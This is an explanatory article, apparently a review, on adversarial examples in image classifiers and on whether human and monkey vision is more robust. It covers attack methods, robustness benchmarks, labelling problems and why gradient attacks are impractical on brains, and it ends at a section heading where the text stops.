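# Adversarial Examples in Brains and Artificial Networks: Are Brains More Robust, and Why Is That Hard to Test?

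## What are adversarial examples, and why were brains thought to be immune?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, to make the system receiving it commit an error. The term comes from machine learning, where most work on adversarial examples uses images. The standard illustration comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), in which a program correctly labels a photograph of a panda. An attacker then adds a faint pattern, about as weak as the smallest step in brightness that an ordinary image file can record, and the program labels the photograph a gibbon, although a person still sees the same panda.

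Researchers soon found that they could do this to almost any artificial neural network that recognises objects, while people looking at the altered pictures noticed little or nothing. Many took this as evidence that biological vision is robust in a way that artificial vision is not, and some hoped to repair networks by copying the brain. But this evidence is weaker than it seems, because attackers usually have complete knowledge of the network, and nobody has that kind of knowledge of a brain.

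The definition itself needs some care once people are among the possible victims. As Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), an adversarial example need not be invisible, and it need not produce an answer that differs from a human's. If either condition belonged to the definition, no person could ever fall for an adversarial example, as a matter of logic and not of biology. What matters is that someone designed the input to cause a mistake. (Whether a heavily altered picture still deserves its old label is a separate problem.)

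### From pixels to probabilities

A digital colour photograph is a list of numbers. At the size most of this research uses, 224 by 224 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, the list has 150,528 entries, each between 0 (dark) and 1 (full brightness). An image classifier is a function that turns such a list into a probability for each class. ImageNet, the photograph collection used for many of the results below, has 1,000 classes. Two smaller collections are CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of colour pictures 32 pixels square, and MNIST, which has handwritten digits.

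Modern classifiers are neural networks, which compute in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer below, applies a simple nonlinear rule (many networks replace negative sums with zero) and passes the result to the next layer. The second-to-last layer represents the picture as a much shorter list of numbers that summarises its content. The final layer uses that summary to compute a raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function then exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentiated scores, which gives positive probabilities that add up to one. The network's answer is the class with the highest probability.

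The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. For each training picture, a loss function measures how wrong the output is. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. It is about 0.1 if that probability is 90% and 4.6 if it is 1%. The gradient of the loss is a list of how fast the loss would change if each weight moved a little. Training repeatedly nudges all the weights in the direction that lowers the loss.

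An attacker runs the same calculation with the roles exchanged. The weights stay fixed, the pixel values become the adjustable quantities, and the attacker goes uphill. For every one of the 150,528 values, the gradient tells the attacker whether raising or lowering it would make the correct answer less probable. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attacker's problem as a constrained maximisation:

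maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original picture, y its correct label, f the classifier and L the loss. The perturbation δ is a list of changes, one for each pixel value, and the perturbation budget ε caps its size. This form of attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong class in advance and minimises the loss for that class instead. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), who coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, had looked for the smallest change that yields a chosen wrong label, rather than setting a budget in advance.

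### How small is small?

Setting a budget for δ requires a way to measure its size. The field mostly uses two measures, or norms. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary distance extended to many dimensions, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest change to any one pixel value.

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)  ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|

Turning one pixel from black to white changes its three values by 1 each, so the change has an ℓ2 norm of √3, about 1.73. An ordinary image file stores each value in 256 steps, which is why budgets are often written as fractions of 255. Changing every value in a 224 × 224 picture by 32/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of (32/255) × √150,528, about 48.7. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) use both norms as reference points in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*.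 Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) give two more in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. Typical ImageNet photographs are about 130 apart in ℓ2 distance, and no two pictures of this size can be more than about 388 apart.

| Change to a 224 × 224 colour picture | ℓ2 norm | ℓ∞ norm |
|---|---|---|
| Every value by 1/255 | 1.52 | 0.004 |
| One pixel from black to white | 1.73 | 1 |
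| Every value by 4/255 | 6.1 | 0.016 |
| Every value by 32/255 | 48.7 | 0.125 |
| One typical photograph into another | about 130 | – |
| All black into all white | 388 | 1 |

A change can be small in one norm and large in another. Adding a single white dot to a dark background produces the maximum ℓ∞ distance but very little ℓ2 distance, while a faint change to every pixel does the opposite. Neither norm measures visibility, but experiments with people help show how noticeable a given distance is. Guo and colleagues briefly showed people two pictures and asked whether they were identical. At an ℓ2 budget of 1, viewers scored 51%, where guessing would give 50%. Gaziv and colleagues estimate that people can still recognise objects under random perturbations up to an ℓ2 norm of about 30, a typical change of about 20/255 per pixel value. That estimate does not cover perturbations designed to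 mislead people.

Budgets also do not carry over between picture sizes. On a CIFAR-10 picture, which has only 3,072 values, the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 change of at most 1.74. A budget can also be too large to be meaningful. Mądry and colleagues note that an attacker who may change every value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey, and no classifier, human or otherwise, could then tell what was in it.

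### Following the gradient

The workhorse for solving the maximisation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss when the aim is to cause errors. It goes like this:

1. The attacker starts with no perturbation, or with a random one inside the budget.
2. The network processes the perturbed picture, and the attacker computes the loss and its gradient with respect to every pixel value.
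3. The attacker takes a small step that raises the loss. Under the ℓ2 norm, the step adds a multiple of the gradient to δ. Under the ℓ∞ norm, Mądry and colleagues use only the gradient's signs and move every value up or down by the same amount.
4. If δ has left the budget, the attacker projects it back to the nearest allowed perturbation. For ℓ2 that means shrinking the whole of δ until its norm equals ε; for ℓ∞ it means cutting each oversized entry back to ε. Pixel values that have strayed outside the range from 0 to 1 go back to its edge.
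5. The attacker repeats steps 2 to 4, often from several random starting points, and keeps the most damaging result.

The ℓ2 version is δ ← Proj(δ + η∇L), where η is the step size. Gaziv and colleagues ran it for 200 steps at their smallest budget, an ℓ2 norm of 0.1, and for 2,000 steps at their largest budget, 50.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, because the loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The peaks were far apart but nearly equal in height, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients will do much better than PGD. This is still unproven, so although a successful attack proves that a network has a weakness, a failed one doesn't rule out weaknesses that another attack could find.

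Goodfellow and colleagues explain how such faint changes can have an effect by starting with a single unit that computes a weighted sum w·x. A perturbation δ adds w·δ to that sum. If the attacker gives every entry of δ the size ε and the sign of the matching weight, the sum grows by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. No pixel value changes by more than ε, but the effect grows in proportion to n, which is 150,528 here. The effects of random noise of the same strength mostly cancel, so their typical total grows only with √n. If the weights are of similar size, the designed pattern moves the sum roughly 388 times as far as the noise does.

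Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same reasoning to apply. They used this reasoning to design an attack, the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step of size ε in the direction of the gradient's signs. This method produced the panda example. Adversarial changes also do more harm than random noise in practice. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that they were hardly readable, yet 51% were still classified correctly. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero.

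### What the attacker knows, and what the defender can do

All of this requires the gradient, and computing the gradient requires every weight in the network. An attack that uses full knowledge of its target is called a white-box attack. An attacker without that knowledge can train or borrow another network, called a surrogate model, run PGD on it, and try the resulting pictures on the real target. This is called a transfer attack. It works because networks share weaknesses, which Szegedy and colleagues noticed from the start. When they altered digits to fool one network, a smaller network got 20.3% of them wrong, though it made no errors on the same digits unaltered or with stronger random noise. Designing a picture to fool several surrogates at once makes it more likely to fool the target too, as Elsayed and colleagues recount from earlier work.

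On the defender's side, the method that has lasted is adversarial training: attack the network while it is learning, and train it to give the right answer anyway. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with their one-step attack on handwritten digits, and the error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. (When the trained network did err, it still gave its wrong answers an average confidence of 81.4%.) Mądry and colleagues later found that networks trained on one-step attacks at larger budgets merely adapted to that one kind of picture and had no resistance to PGD. They put the stronger attack inside the training loop, which turns training into a problem with two layers:

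minimise over the weights θ: the average of [ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the pictures that the attack has just produced. Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because every training step contains several attack steps. It also needs large networks. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks this way, the networks ended up assigning every picture to the same class.

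Their results on CIFAR-10 also show how much an attack's success depends on the attacker's access to the network. They tested an adversarially trained network that classified 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly, and attacked it using PGD with a budget of 8/255. When they used the network's own gradients, accuracy fell to 50.0% after seven steps and 45.8% after twenty. When they computed the seven-step attack on an independently trained copy, accuracy was 64.2%. When they computed it on a network with the same architecture that had trained only on ordinary images, accuracy was 86.0%, so a tester with only that surrogate would have called the attacked network practically immune.

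### From the eye to inferior temporal cortex

Primates recognise objects mainly through a chain of brain areas called the ventral visual pathway. Signals from the retina pass through a relay in the thalamus to the primary visual cortex (V1) at the back of the head, where neurons respond to simple features such as an edge at a particular place and angle. The signals then pass through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, low on the side of the brain. IT is the pathway's last stage, about six anatomical steps in. Its neurons respond to complex things such as faces, hands and particular kinds of object, and their combined activity supports the judgement of what an object is. Guo and colleagues therefore treat IT, loosely, as the counterpart of a network's last layer before the class scores.

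Most of what we know about single neurons in IT comes from electrodes in monkeys. Guo and colleagues implanted two small grids of electrodes in IT, showed pictures for a tenth of a second each, and counted the electrical pulses, or spikes, at each electrode between 70 and 170 milliseconds after a picture appeared. This gives one number per electrode each time a picture is shown, much like the activation of a unit in a network. But one electrode often picks up several neighbouring neurons, so researchers refer to a neural site rather than a neuron, and the count varies between showings of the same picture. Recordings also use a few hundred electrodes at most, so they miss nearly all of IT, as well as the stages before it.

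### The belief that people are immune

The belief that brains are immune goes back to the first papers on adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues altered photographs so that AlexNet, a leading network of the day, labelled every one of them an ostrich. The average change was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two steps of an ordinary image file, and they had to magnify the changes tenfold to show readers where they were. The result surprised them because they thought it obvious that a tiny perturbation cannot change an object's category. Goodfellow and colleagues described such pictures as indistinguishable from the originals to the human eye, and compared the networks to a Potemkin village that holds up only on natural pictures. Both papers use the human eye as the standard, but neither reports an experiment on people.

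Researchers had used human vision as a standard for judging networks, but they came to treat its robustness as a finding. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues described the current understanding as being that transferable adversarial examples have no effect on human perception, though they added that nobody had investigated the matter thoroughly. In 2022, Guo and colleagues reported a general belief that primate vision is the gold standard of robustness and that networks built to mimic it would become robust too. The view persists in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, where Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) write that networks are nowhere near as robust as human vision, but add the qualification "or at least the perturbations that fool neural networks do not fool humans".

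The early evidence supports only that weaker, qualified claim. The ostrich pictures were made using AlexNet's gradients, so showing them to a person is a transfer attack with a standard network as the surrogate. Under the same kind of attack, the network of Mądry and colleagues still classified 86.0% of images correctly, but an attack using its own gradients made it get about half of those wrong. People may be immune, or they may, like that network, be vulnerable to attacks designed specifically for them. We can't tell which from the fact that nobody mistook a bus for an ostrich.

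### How vulnerable artificial vision is now

Networks are still vulnerable to adversarial examples, although more than a decade of work has made them less so. Researchers usually measure this with robust accuracy, which is ideally the share of test pictures that a network classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Nobody can check every perturbation, so in practice they report the share still classified correctly under the strongest attacks tried. Salvatore and colleagues stress that every published value is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

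In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues keep a public ranking of defended networks, tested with a fixed set of four attacks called AutoAttack. They admit only defences that have usable gradients, involve no randomness and run no optimisation while classifying. Defences that break these rules often score well through gradient masking, which spoils the gradients attackers rely on but leaves the underlying weakness in place. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255, a standard network in the ranking classifies 94.78% of unaltered pictures correctly and 0.00% of attacked ones. The best defended network classifies 93.68% of unaltered pictures and 73.71% of attacked ones correctly. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues had reached 45.8% of attacked pictures at the same budget, against a weaker attack, so the progress is considerable.

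ImageNet is harder, and researchers usually test it at half that budget, 4/255. The top network in the ranking has a clean accuracy of 78.80% and a robust accuracy of 62.12%, according to Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, whose main interest is how poorly such networks match human judgements, tabulated four strong ones on a sample of 1,000 ImageNet pictures:

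| Adversarially trained network | Clean accuracy | Under 100 steps of PGD | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% |

With a sample of that size, each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the order of the last two may be due to chance. In all four models, AutoAttack finds failures that 100 steps of PGD miss. Even Swin-L misclassifies about 22% of the pictures it had classified correctly when each pixel value can change by at most 4 out of 255, and ResNet-101 misclassifies about 41%.

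Bunzel also finds that the 30 defended ImageNet networks in the ranking are less accurate on ordinary pictures, averaging 8.5 points below undefended networks with the same architecture. The newest network in the ranking dates from 2024, so the ranking may not reflect the best possible today. Its scores can also change. Bunzel gives a robust accuracy of 75.28% for a CIFAR-10 network that RobustBench lists at 73.10%. The lower number is safer, since a better attack can only reduce robust accuracy.

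The robustness gained from adversarial training is also fairly specific. In a demonstration that comes with RobustBench, Croce and colleagues add heavy simulated fog to CIFAR-10 pictures. The standard network still classifies 74.4% of them correctly, compared with between 22.0% and 38.8% for three adversarially trained networks. Adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of corruption, but "robust" in this literature means only robust to perturbations up to a stated size, measured in a stated norm.

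CLIP, which learns from pictures paired with text rather than from a fixed list of labels, is also vulnerable to adversarial examples. It classifies a picture by finding the caption that fits it best. Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for the vulnerability. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until CLIP matched the result to a caption such as "a photo of a bedroom" far more strongly than it normally matches real photographs to simple captions. The resulting images varied along more than 135,000 of the 150,528 possible dimensions, whereas real photographs of such a scene vary along about 20. A gibberish caption gave much the same result. If the images that a network confidently assigns to a class vary along nearly every dimension, any picture should have one of them close by.

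Salvatore and colleagues found that, across 18 networks, robust accuracy was higher where this dimensionality was lower. Their account predicts this, but the correlation doesn't show which of the two causes the other. In most classes, even the most robust networks had a dimensionality far above that of natural photographs. The networks showed signs of agreeing with human perception only in the few classes where their dimensionality came close to that of the photographs.

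## What would count as fooling a brain?

The statement that people are more robust than networks runs together three claims:

- People resist images made to fool networks. An attacker designs a perturbation on a network and shows the result to a person, who still names the object correctly.
- People resist every small change to an image, including changes designed to fool people.
- Neurons in the visual system resist small changes. The measure here is adversarial sensitivity, the largest change in the response of a unit or neural site that a perturbation within the budget can cause.

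A brain can be fooled in one sense but not in another. Someone who isn't fooled by any image made for a network might still misname a picture designed to fool people. A perturbation might also greatly change one neuron's response without changing what the person sees, because recognition depends on the combined activity of many neurons.

Nearly all the evidence that people are immune comes from images made for networks, so it compares white-box attacks on networks with transfer attacks on people. Researchers who test defended networks wouldn't accept this comparison. In their guide to such tests, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) insist that attacks must be adapted to the system under test, and they explicitly apply this rule to measurements of the gap between humans and machines. They also call that gap "astonishingly large", but they base this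 on perturbations designed for machines, so by their own standard nobody had measured it.

Research on cropped photographs has produced a similar mistake, with the roles reversed. Shimon Ullman and colleagues cropped or blurred photographs step by step until most people could no longer recognise the object. Between the smallest recognisable crop and a slightly poorer one, the share of people who got it right fell by 0.71. On the same crops, the drop for computer vision algorithms was only 0.14, and the researchers concluded that machines lacked features critical for recognition. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* repeated the search using crops chosen for a network, and found a drop of 0.99 for the network, at different crops from those where people failed. Adversarial examples made on networks come from the edge of machine recognition, so it isn't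 surprising that people cope with them.

### Who decides what the picture shows?

To say that someone was fooled, we need a correct answer that does not come from that person. Some tasks have one. Elsayed and colleagues point out, for example, that whether a number is prime doesn't depend on what anybody thinks. For pictures, the correct answer usually comes from human judgement. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) uses O for the "oracle" that gives every image its true label, which in practice means a group of people. An adversarial example for a classifier f is then an input x* designed so that f(x*) ≠ O(x*). If we test the same people who supply the labels, the condition becomes O(x*) ≠ O(x*), which no picture can satisfy because their judgement defines the truth.

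Visual illusions mostly avoid this problem because we can measure whether the viewer is wrong. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal, and anyone can check the lengths with a ruler. Like adversarial examples, illusions are inputs designed to cause errors, so brains aren't immune to designed images in general. But as Elsayed and colleagues note, illusions generally don't look like small perturbations of natural images, and nobody finds them by optimising a network's loss. The errors also tend to concern length, brightness or motion rather than what an object is. So we can't learn from illusions whether a small change to a photograph of a dog could make people see a cat.

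No physical measurement can establish whether a picture shows a dog. As a working standard, Elsayed and colleagues use the label that people gave the unaltered image, and assume that the perturbation is too small to change the true class. Their viewers saw each picture for a fraction of a second, while people with unlimited time generally still saw the original object. A hurried viewer's different answer therefore counts as a mistake. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) includes a small check of this kind. Six people without a time limit named photographs covered with geometric masks that had fooled some networks, and they were right more than 93% of the time at every level of difficulty. The networks' wrong answers therefore count as errors, because the objects were still recognisable under the masks.

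This answer stops working if the aim is to fool people who can look for as long as they like, because there is no more careful human judge. Elsayed and colleagues concede that such work will need a better source of truth than human labelling. They show a hard case that they kept out of their experiment, a photograph of a cat that already looked rather like a dog, altered so that it looks more like one even on long inspection. The result could be a picture of a cat that fools people, or it could now be a picture of a dog. Keeping the original label, "cat", would settle the question only by stipulation.

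Scoring answers against the original label also gives odd results when the alteration destroys the picture. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) reverses the usual attack by making large changes that keep the network's answer the same. At an ℓ2 norm of about 16, CIFAR-10 pictures became coloured noise, but the network still gave every one its original label with nearly full confidence. A second network, not used in the attack, recognised about 49% of them, and a pilot with five participants also found a gap between people and the attacked network. By this rule the attacked network is always right and the people are often wrong, though we wouldn't call their answers a failure of human vision.

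### When a small change is a real one

Tramèr and colleagues argue that the perturbation budgets in use are often large enough to change what a picture shows. They replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, and a hermit crab with a strawberry, at ℓ2 norms of only 19 and 22. Random noise of the same norm is imperceptible. The replacements fit within these norms because ℓ2 adds up changes over the whole picture, and a small object takes up little of it. If the new object differs from the old by 0.25 in every color channel, a norm of 19 is enough to repaint about 1,900 pixels, a patch 44 pixels square.

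They then tested the point on MNIST digits, where networks can withstand very large ℓ∞ budgets. For each digit, a program found the most similar digit of a different class and used it to guide the changes. Forty people labelled the results, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. The program changed the label of 21% of digits at a budget of 0.3 and 37% at 0.4. When one of the researchers edited digits by hand within the 0.4 budget, 88% of the labels changed.

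One network in the test came with a proof that it would label at least 87% of test digits correctly under any perturbation up to 0.4. The proof was sound, but it assumed that such perturbations never change the correct label. On the hand-edited digits, the network's labels matched people's only 12% of the time, because it kept giving the original label after the edits had turned the digits into different ones.

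A better norm is unlikely to solve this. If a distance measure matched human judgement perfectly, any picture would be closer to pictures of its own class than to pictures of any other. We could then label every new picture correctly by copying the label of its nearest neighbour. Tramèr and colleagues use this argument to prove that finding such a measure is as hard as solving the whole recognition task.

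A budget of 0.4 is much larger than the 8/255 (about 0.03) usually used for the colour photographs in CIFAR-10. But even 8/255 may be too much. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) examined the failures of their own network, which set a CIFAR-10 record at the time with 73.71% robust accuracy. AutoAttack had made it misclassify 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 labelled those attacked pictures, and the three people later labelled the originals. Each person did at least 21% worse on the attacked versions.

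The researchers judged 727 of the pictures "invalid" because they no longer clearly showed the original object. A picture counted as valid if two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid pictures, the network and most raters made the same wrong choice; the rest were ambiguous. Average human accuracy would be 90.46% if the raters named all the other 7,371 pictures correctly, which the study assumed but did not test.

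The estimate is weakly supported because it relies on three raters from the research team. It also doesn't measure human robust accuracy. The attacks exploited the network's weaknesses, and Bartoldson and colleagues say in a footnote that the numbers don't show how people would do against attacks aimed at them. Still, the study gives reason to doubt that changes within a budget of 8/255 always preserve the true class. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) reports a similar anecdote. A lecture audience saw two pictures altered within that budget and mostly chose the same wrong answers as the attacked network, "road" for a house and "mountain" for the sea. This is weak evidence, since there were only two pictures and a short list of possible answers.

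Bartoldson and colleagues run into the same labelling problem, because they describe attacked pictures that mislead people in two ways. In one caption, they present these pictures as showing "brittleness in human visual perception". In the main analysis, they treat them as invalid data, and removing them raises the estimate of human accuracy from 90.46% to 96.46%. Part of that rise is automatic, since the pictures were counted as invalid because people got them wrong. Both descriptions are defensible, but a benchmark that discards every picture that misleads people can't serve as evidence that people are hard to mislead.

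Noticing a change is also different from misnaming the object, since someone who spots odd speckles on a bird may still be sure it is a bird. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people whether bird photographs had been tampered with. Each person judged ten photographs in five versions: the original and four with ℓ∞ perturbations of 1, 2, 4 and 8 out of 255. People almost always missed the weakest perturbation. They detected those of 4/255 or more in a majority of cases, and those of 8/255 more than 80% of the time. The participants had seen examples and knew what to look for, so casual viewers would probably notice less.

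### What a failed attack proves

Let R(ε) be the true robust accuracy of a person or a network within the budget ε, and let R_A(ε) be the share of pictures that they still name correctly under one particular attack, A. The rule that holds for the published scores of networks holds for people too:

R(ε) ≤ R_A(ε)

An attack can only give an upper bound on robustness. Suppose a white-box attack reduces a network's accuracy to 0%, while people still classify 95% of the same images correctly. The network's robust accuracy is then exactly 0%, but the human figure could be anywhere from 0% to 95%. Showing that people are more robust would require a lower bound above 0% on the human figure. Mathematical proofs can provide lower bounds for some networks, but they require a complete description of the system, which nobody has for a brain.

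Random noise is an even weaker test. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails on one input in a billion. A million random trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, while a good attacker would find one directly. So people's tolerance for a lot of random noise is only weak evidence that they would tolerate the worst perturbation of the same size.

When an attack on a network fails, researchers can check whether the attack was too weak. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes modifying the defended network so that it is certain to have adversarial examples, then running the same attack on it. If the attack finds none there either, its failure on the original network is little evidence that the original is robust. Experiments on people lack this control because researchers can't modify a person to guarantee that adversarial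 examples exist.

A successful attack is much more informative than a failed one, provided that the picture still shows what it showed before. It proves that a weakness exists, and better attacks can only reveal more, so Gaziv and colleagues, who used networks to design pictures that change what people report, describe their results as lower bounds on human vulnerability. A failed attack is ambiguous. People with plenty of time resist pictures that sway hurried viewers, but Elsayed and colleagues note that these people may still be highly vulnerable to perturbations that nobody can find using the available networks.

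### Matching the conditions

Nobody can run a white-box attack on a person, so the only way to equalise the attacker's knowledge is to limit what the attacker knows about the network. Gaziv and colleagues do this by comparing people with a second network of the same type, trained from a different random start, instead of the network used to design the pictures. The pictures are then a transfer attack on both the people and the second network, though the second network is much more similar to the first than any person is.

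The rest of the test needs matching too. *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* summarises the psychologist Chaz Firestone's recipe as limiting machines like humans, limiting humans like machines, and fitting the task to the species. This recipe relies on a distinction between performance and competence, which *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* also discusses. A poor score may come from how the test was given rather than from a lack of ability.

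The brain and the network must face the same limit on how much the attack can change the picture, in the same norm and at the same picture size, and researchers need to check that the attack stayed within it. Fort found that one team's attack on a defended network applied a limit of 8/255 in each round but started each round from the previous round's output, so the changes could add up. The total change reached about 30/255 after four rounds and could reach 160/255 after all twenty. The team had reported almost no robustness. With the limit enforced, and on a stronger version of the defence, Fort measured robustness of more than 20%.

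What counts as an error depends on the answer options. A network choosing among 1,000 ImageNet classes fails if it confuses two breeds of retriever, but a person choosing between "dog" and "cat" doesn't have to tell the breeds apart. Guessing would be right half the time with the two options Elsayed and colleagues offered, and 11% of the time with the nine Gaziv and colleagues offered.

Viewing time matters because most of the networks in these comparisons process a picture in a single pass, while a person can move their eyes and look again. Elsayed and colleagues showed each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a series of high-contrast patterns to interrupt further processing. Gaziv and colleagues showed each picture for 200 milliseconds, with no such patterns afterward. The same person could do worse under the first set of conditions than under the second without being any less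 robust.

The size of the image on the retina determines how much of a perturbation reaches the brain. People see fine detail only in about the central five degrees of the visual field. Elsayed and colleagues used pictures about 14 degrees wide, so they blurred the networks' input towards the edges to match human vision. Gaziv and colleagues used pictures about 6 degrees wide, which fell mostly within the central region.

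People also sometimes press the wrong button. Someone with perfect vision who picks at random among nine options on 5% of trials will be wrong on about 4.4% of all trials, and an experimenter could mistake these errors for successful attacks. Gaziv and colleagues estimated each person's lapse rate by mixing in pictures of plain blue circles and triangles, which anyone paying attention should get right, and corrected the other results for it.

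## Why can the strongest attacks not be run on a brain?

A white-box attack such as PGD requires the strength of every connection in the target, an exact gradient, the same response each time a picture is repeated, and as many queries (showings of a picture to the target) as the attacker wants. A network on the attacker's own computer provides all of these. One backward pass through its layers gives the gradient for all 150,528 pixel values at once, and takes about as long as classifying a few pictures. Guo and colleagues could therefore run PGD from 100 random starting points, with 250 steps from each, and keep the largest effect when they measured the adversarial sensitivity of single network units.

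Nobody has measured all the connection strengths in a primate's visual system, so researchers cannot compute a gradient for it. They can only show a picture and record the response, which in people is usually a button press. In the experiment by Elsayed and colleagues, 38 people each completed between 140 and 950 trials of about three seconds each. Brain scans provide more information than a single choice, but they pool the activity of large populations of neurons. Electrodes can record single neural sites, though only very few of them. The table uses figures from Elsayed and colleagues for people and from Guo and colleagues for monkeys.

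| | Network | Person pressing buttons | Monkey with electrodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection strengths | All known | Unknown | Unknown |
| Gradient | Exact | None | None |
| Result of one query | Every class score and unit activation | One of two answers | Spike counts at 21 sites |
| Same picture, same result? | Yes | Not always | No |
| Queries available | Practically unlimited | At most 950 per person | At most about 90,000 in a five-hour session |

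### Why random testing fails

The simplest attack without a gradient is to try random perturbations and keep the most damaging one. With 150,528 dimensions, this hardly works at all. Suppose that the target's response is close to linear for small changes. There is then a single worst direction, and the effect of any perturbation depends only on its component along that direction. The squared components of a random perturbation along D perpendicular directions add up to ε², where ε is its ℓ2 norm. No direction is favoured, so each squared component averages ε²/D, and the typical component along the worst direction is

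ε/√D = ε/√150,528 ≈ ε/388

A random perturbation therefore has about 1/388 of the effect of the worst one of the same size, the same ratio as for the single linear unit that Goodfellow and colleagues considered. Trying more random perturbations helps little, because the components follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of ε/388, and the largest of a million draws is typically about five standard deviations out. The best of a million random perturbations would therefore have little more than 1% of the worst-case effect, and showing them all at five pictures a second would take 56 hours.

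*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves a version of this for linear classifiers, which tolerate random noise about √D times as large as the smallest adversarial perturbation, up to a constant factor. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) adds a result that is more encouraging for an attacker who has time to search only a randomly chosen subspace of m dimensions. If the attacker can find the smallest adversarial perturbation in that subspace, then for a linear classifier it is only about √(D/m) times as large as the smallest one overall. Searching 1% of the dimensions this way therefore yields a perturbation about ten times as large as the smallest, compared with 388 times for random noise.

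Guo and colleagues think neuroscientists had underestimated how sensitive neurons are to small changes in a picture because they relied on random or otherwise undesigned changes.

### Measuring a gradient by hand

An attacker who can't compute a gradient can still measure one. The attacker shows the picture and records the response r, then changes a single pixel value by a small amount h and shows the picture again. The change in the response, divided by h, estimates one entry of the gradient:

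∂r/∂xᵢ ≈ [r(x + h·eᵢ) − r(x)] / h

Here eᵢ is a picture that is 1 at pixel value i and 0 everywhere else. The attacker then has to do the same for the other 150,527 values.

Guo and colleagues showed their monkeys each picture for 100 milliseconds, followed by 100 milliseconds of grey, or five pictures a second. At that rate, one pass through the pixel values takes about 8.4 hours and gives the gradient for one step of PGD. Each step changes the picture, so the attacker has to measure the gradient again before the next one. An attack with 250 steps takes about 2,090 hours, or 418 sessions of five hours. Starting from 100 different points, as Guo and colleagues did for network units, would take 24 years without a break.

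All of that is for one photograph and one neural site. Electrodes record several sites at once, so the first pass could be used for all of them, but after the first step each site would need its own version of the picture.

The calculation also assumes that a neuron responds identically every time, which neurons don't do. Averaging n showings reduces the random error by a factor of √n. To bring the error down to the size of the effect, the attacker needs roughly

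n ≈ (noise ÷ effect)²

showings. An effect one tenth as large as the noise takes 100 showings, and an effect one hundredth as large takes 10,000.

Changing a single pixel value probably has a much smaller effect than that. Suppose the worst perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 1 changes a neuron's response by as much as the response normally varies between showings of the same image. Changing one pixel value over its whole range, from 0 to 1, also has an ℓ2 norm of 1, but its effect is typically 388 times smaller. Averaging out the variation then takes about 388², or 150,000, showings per value, and measuring one gradient takes 144 years. With only one showing per value, the measurement would take 8.4 hours but yield a direction no better than a random one.

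Changing every pixel value at once is more efficient. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard estimator, which adds many random patterns to the picture, one at a time, and averages them, weighting each by how much it changed the output. A random pattern can be much larger than a change to one pixel value, so its effect is easier to distinguish from the noise. In the same example, patterns with an ℓ2 norm of 30, which still leave the object recognisable to people, would reduce the continuous viewing time from 144 years to about 58 days. That is still the time for a single gradient, and it optimistically assumes that the response stays linear over such large changes.

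### Attacks that need fewer queries

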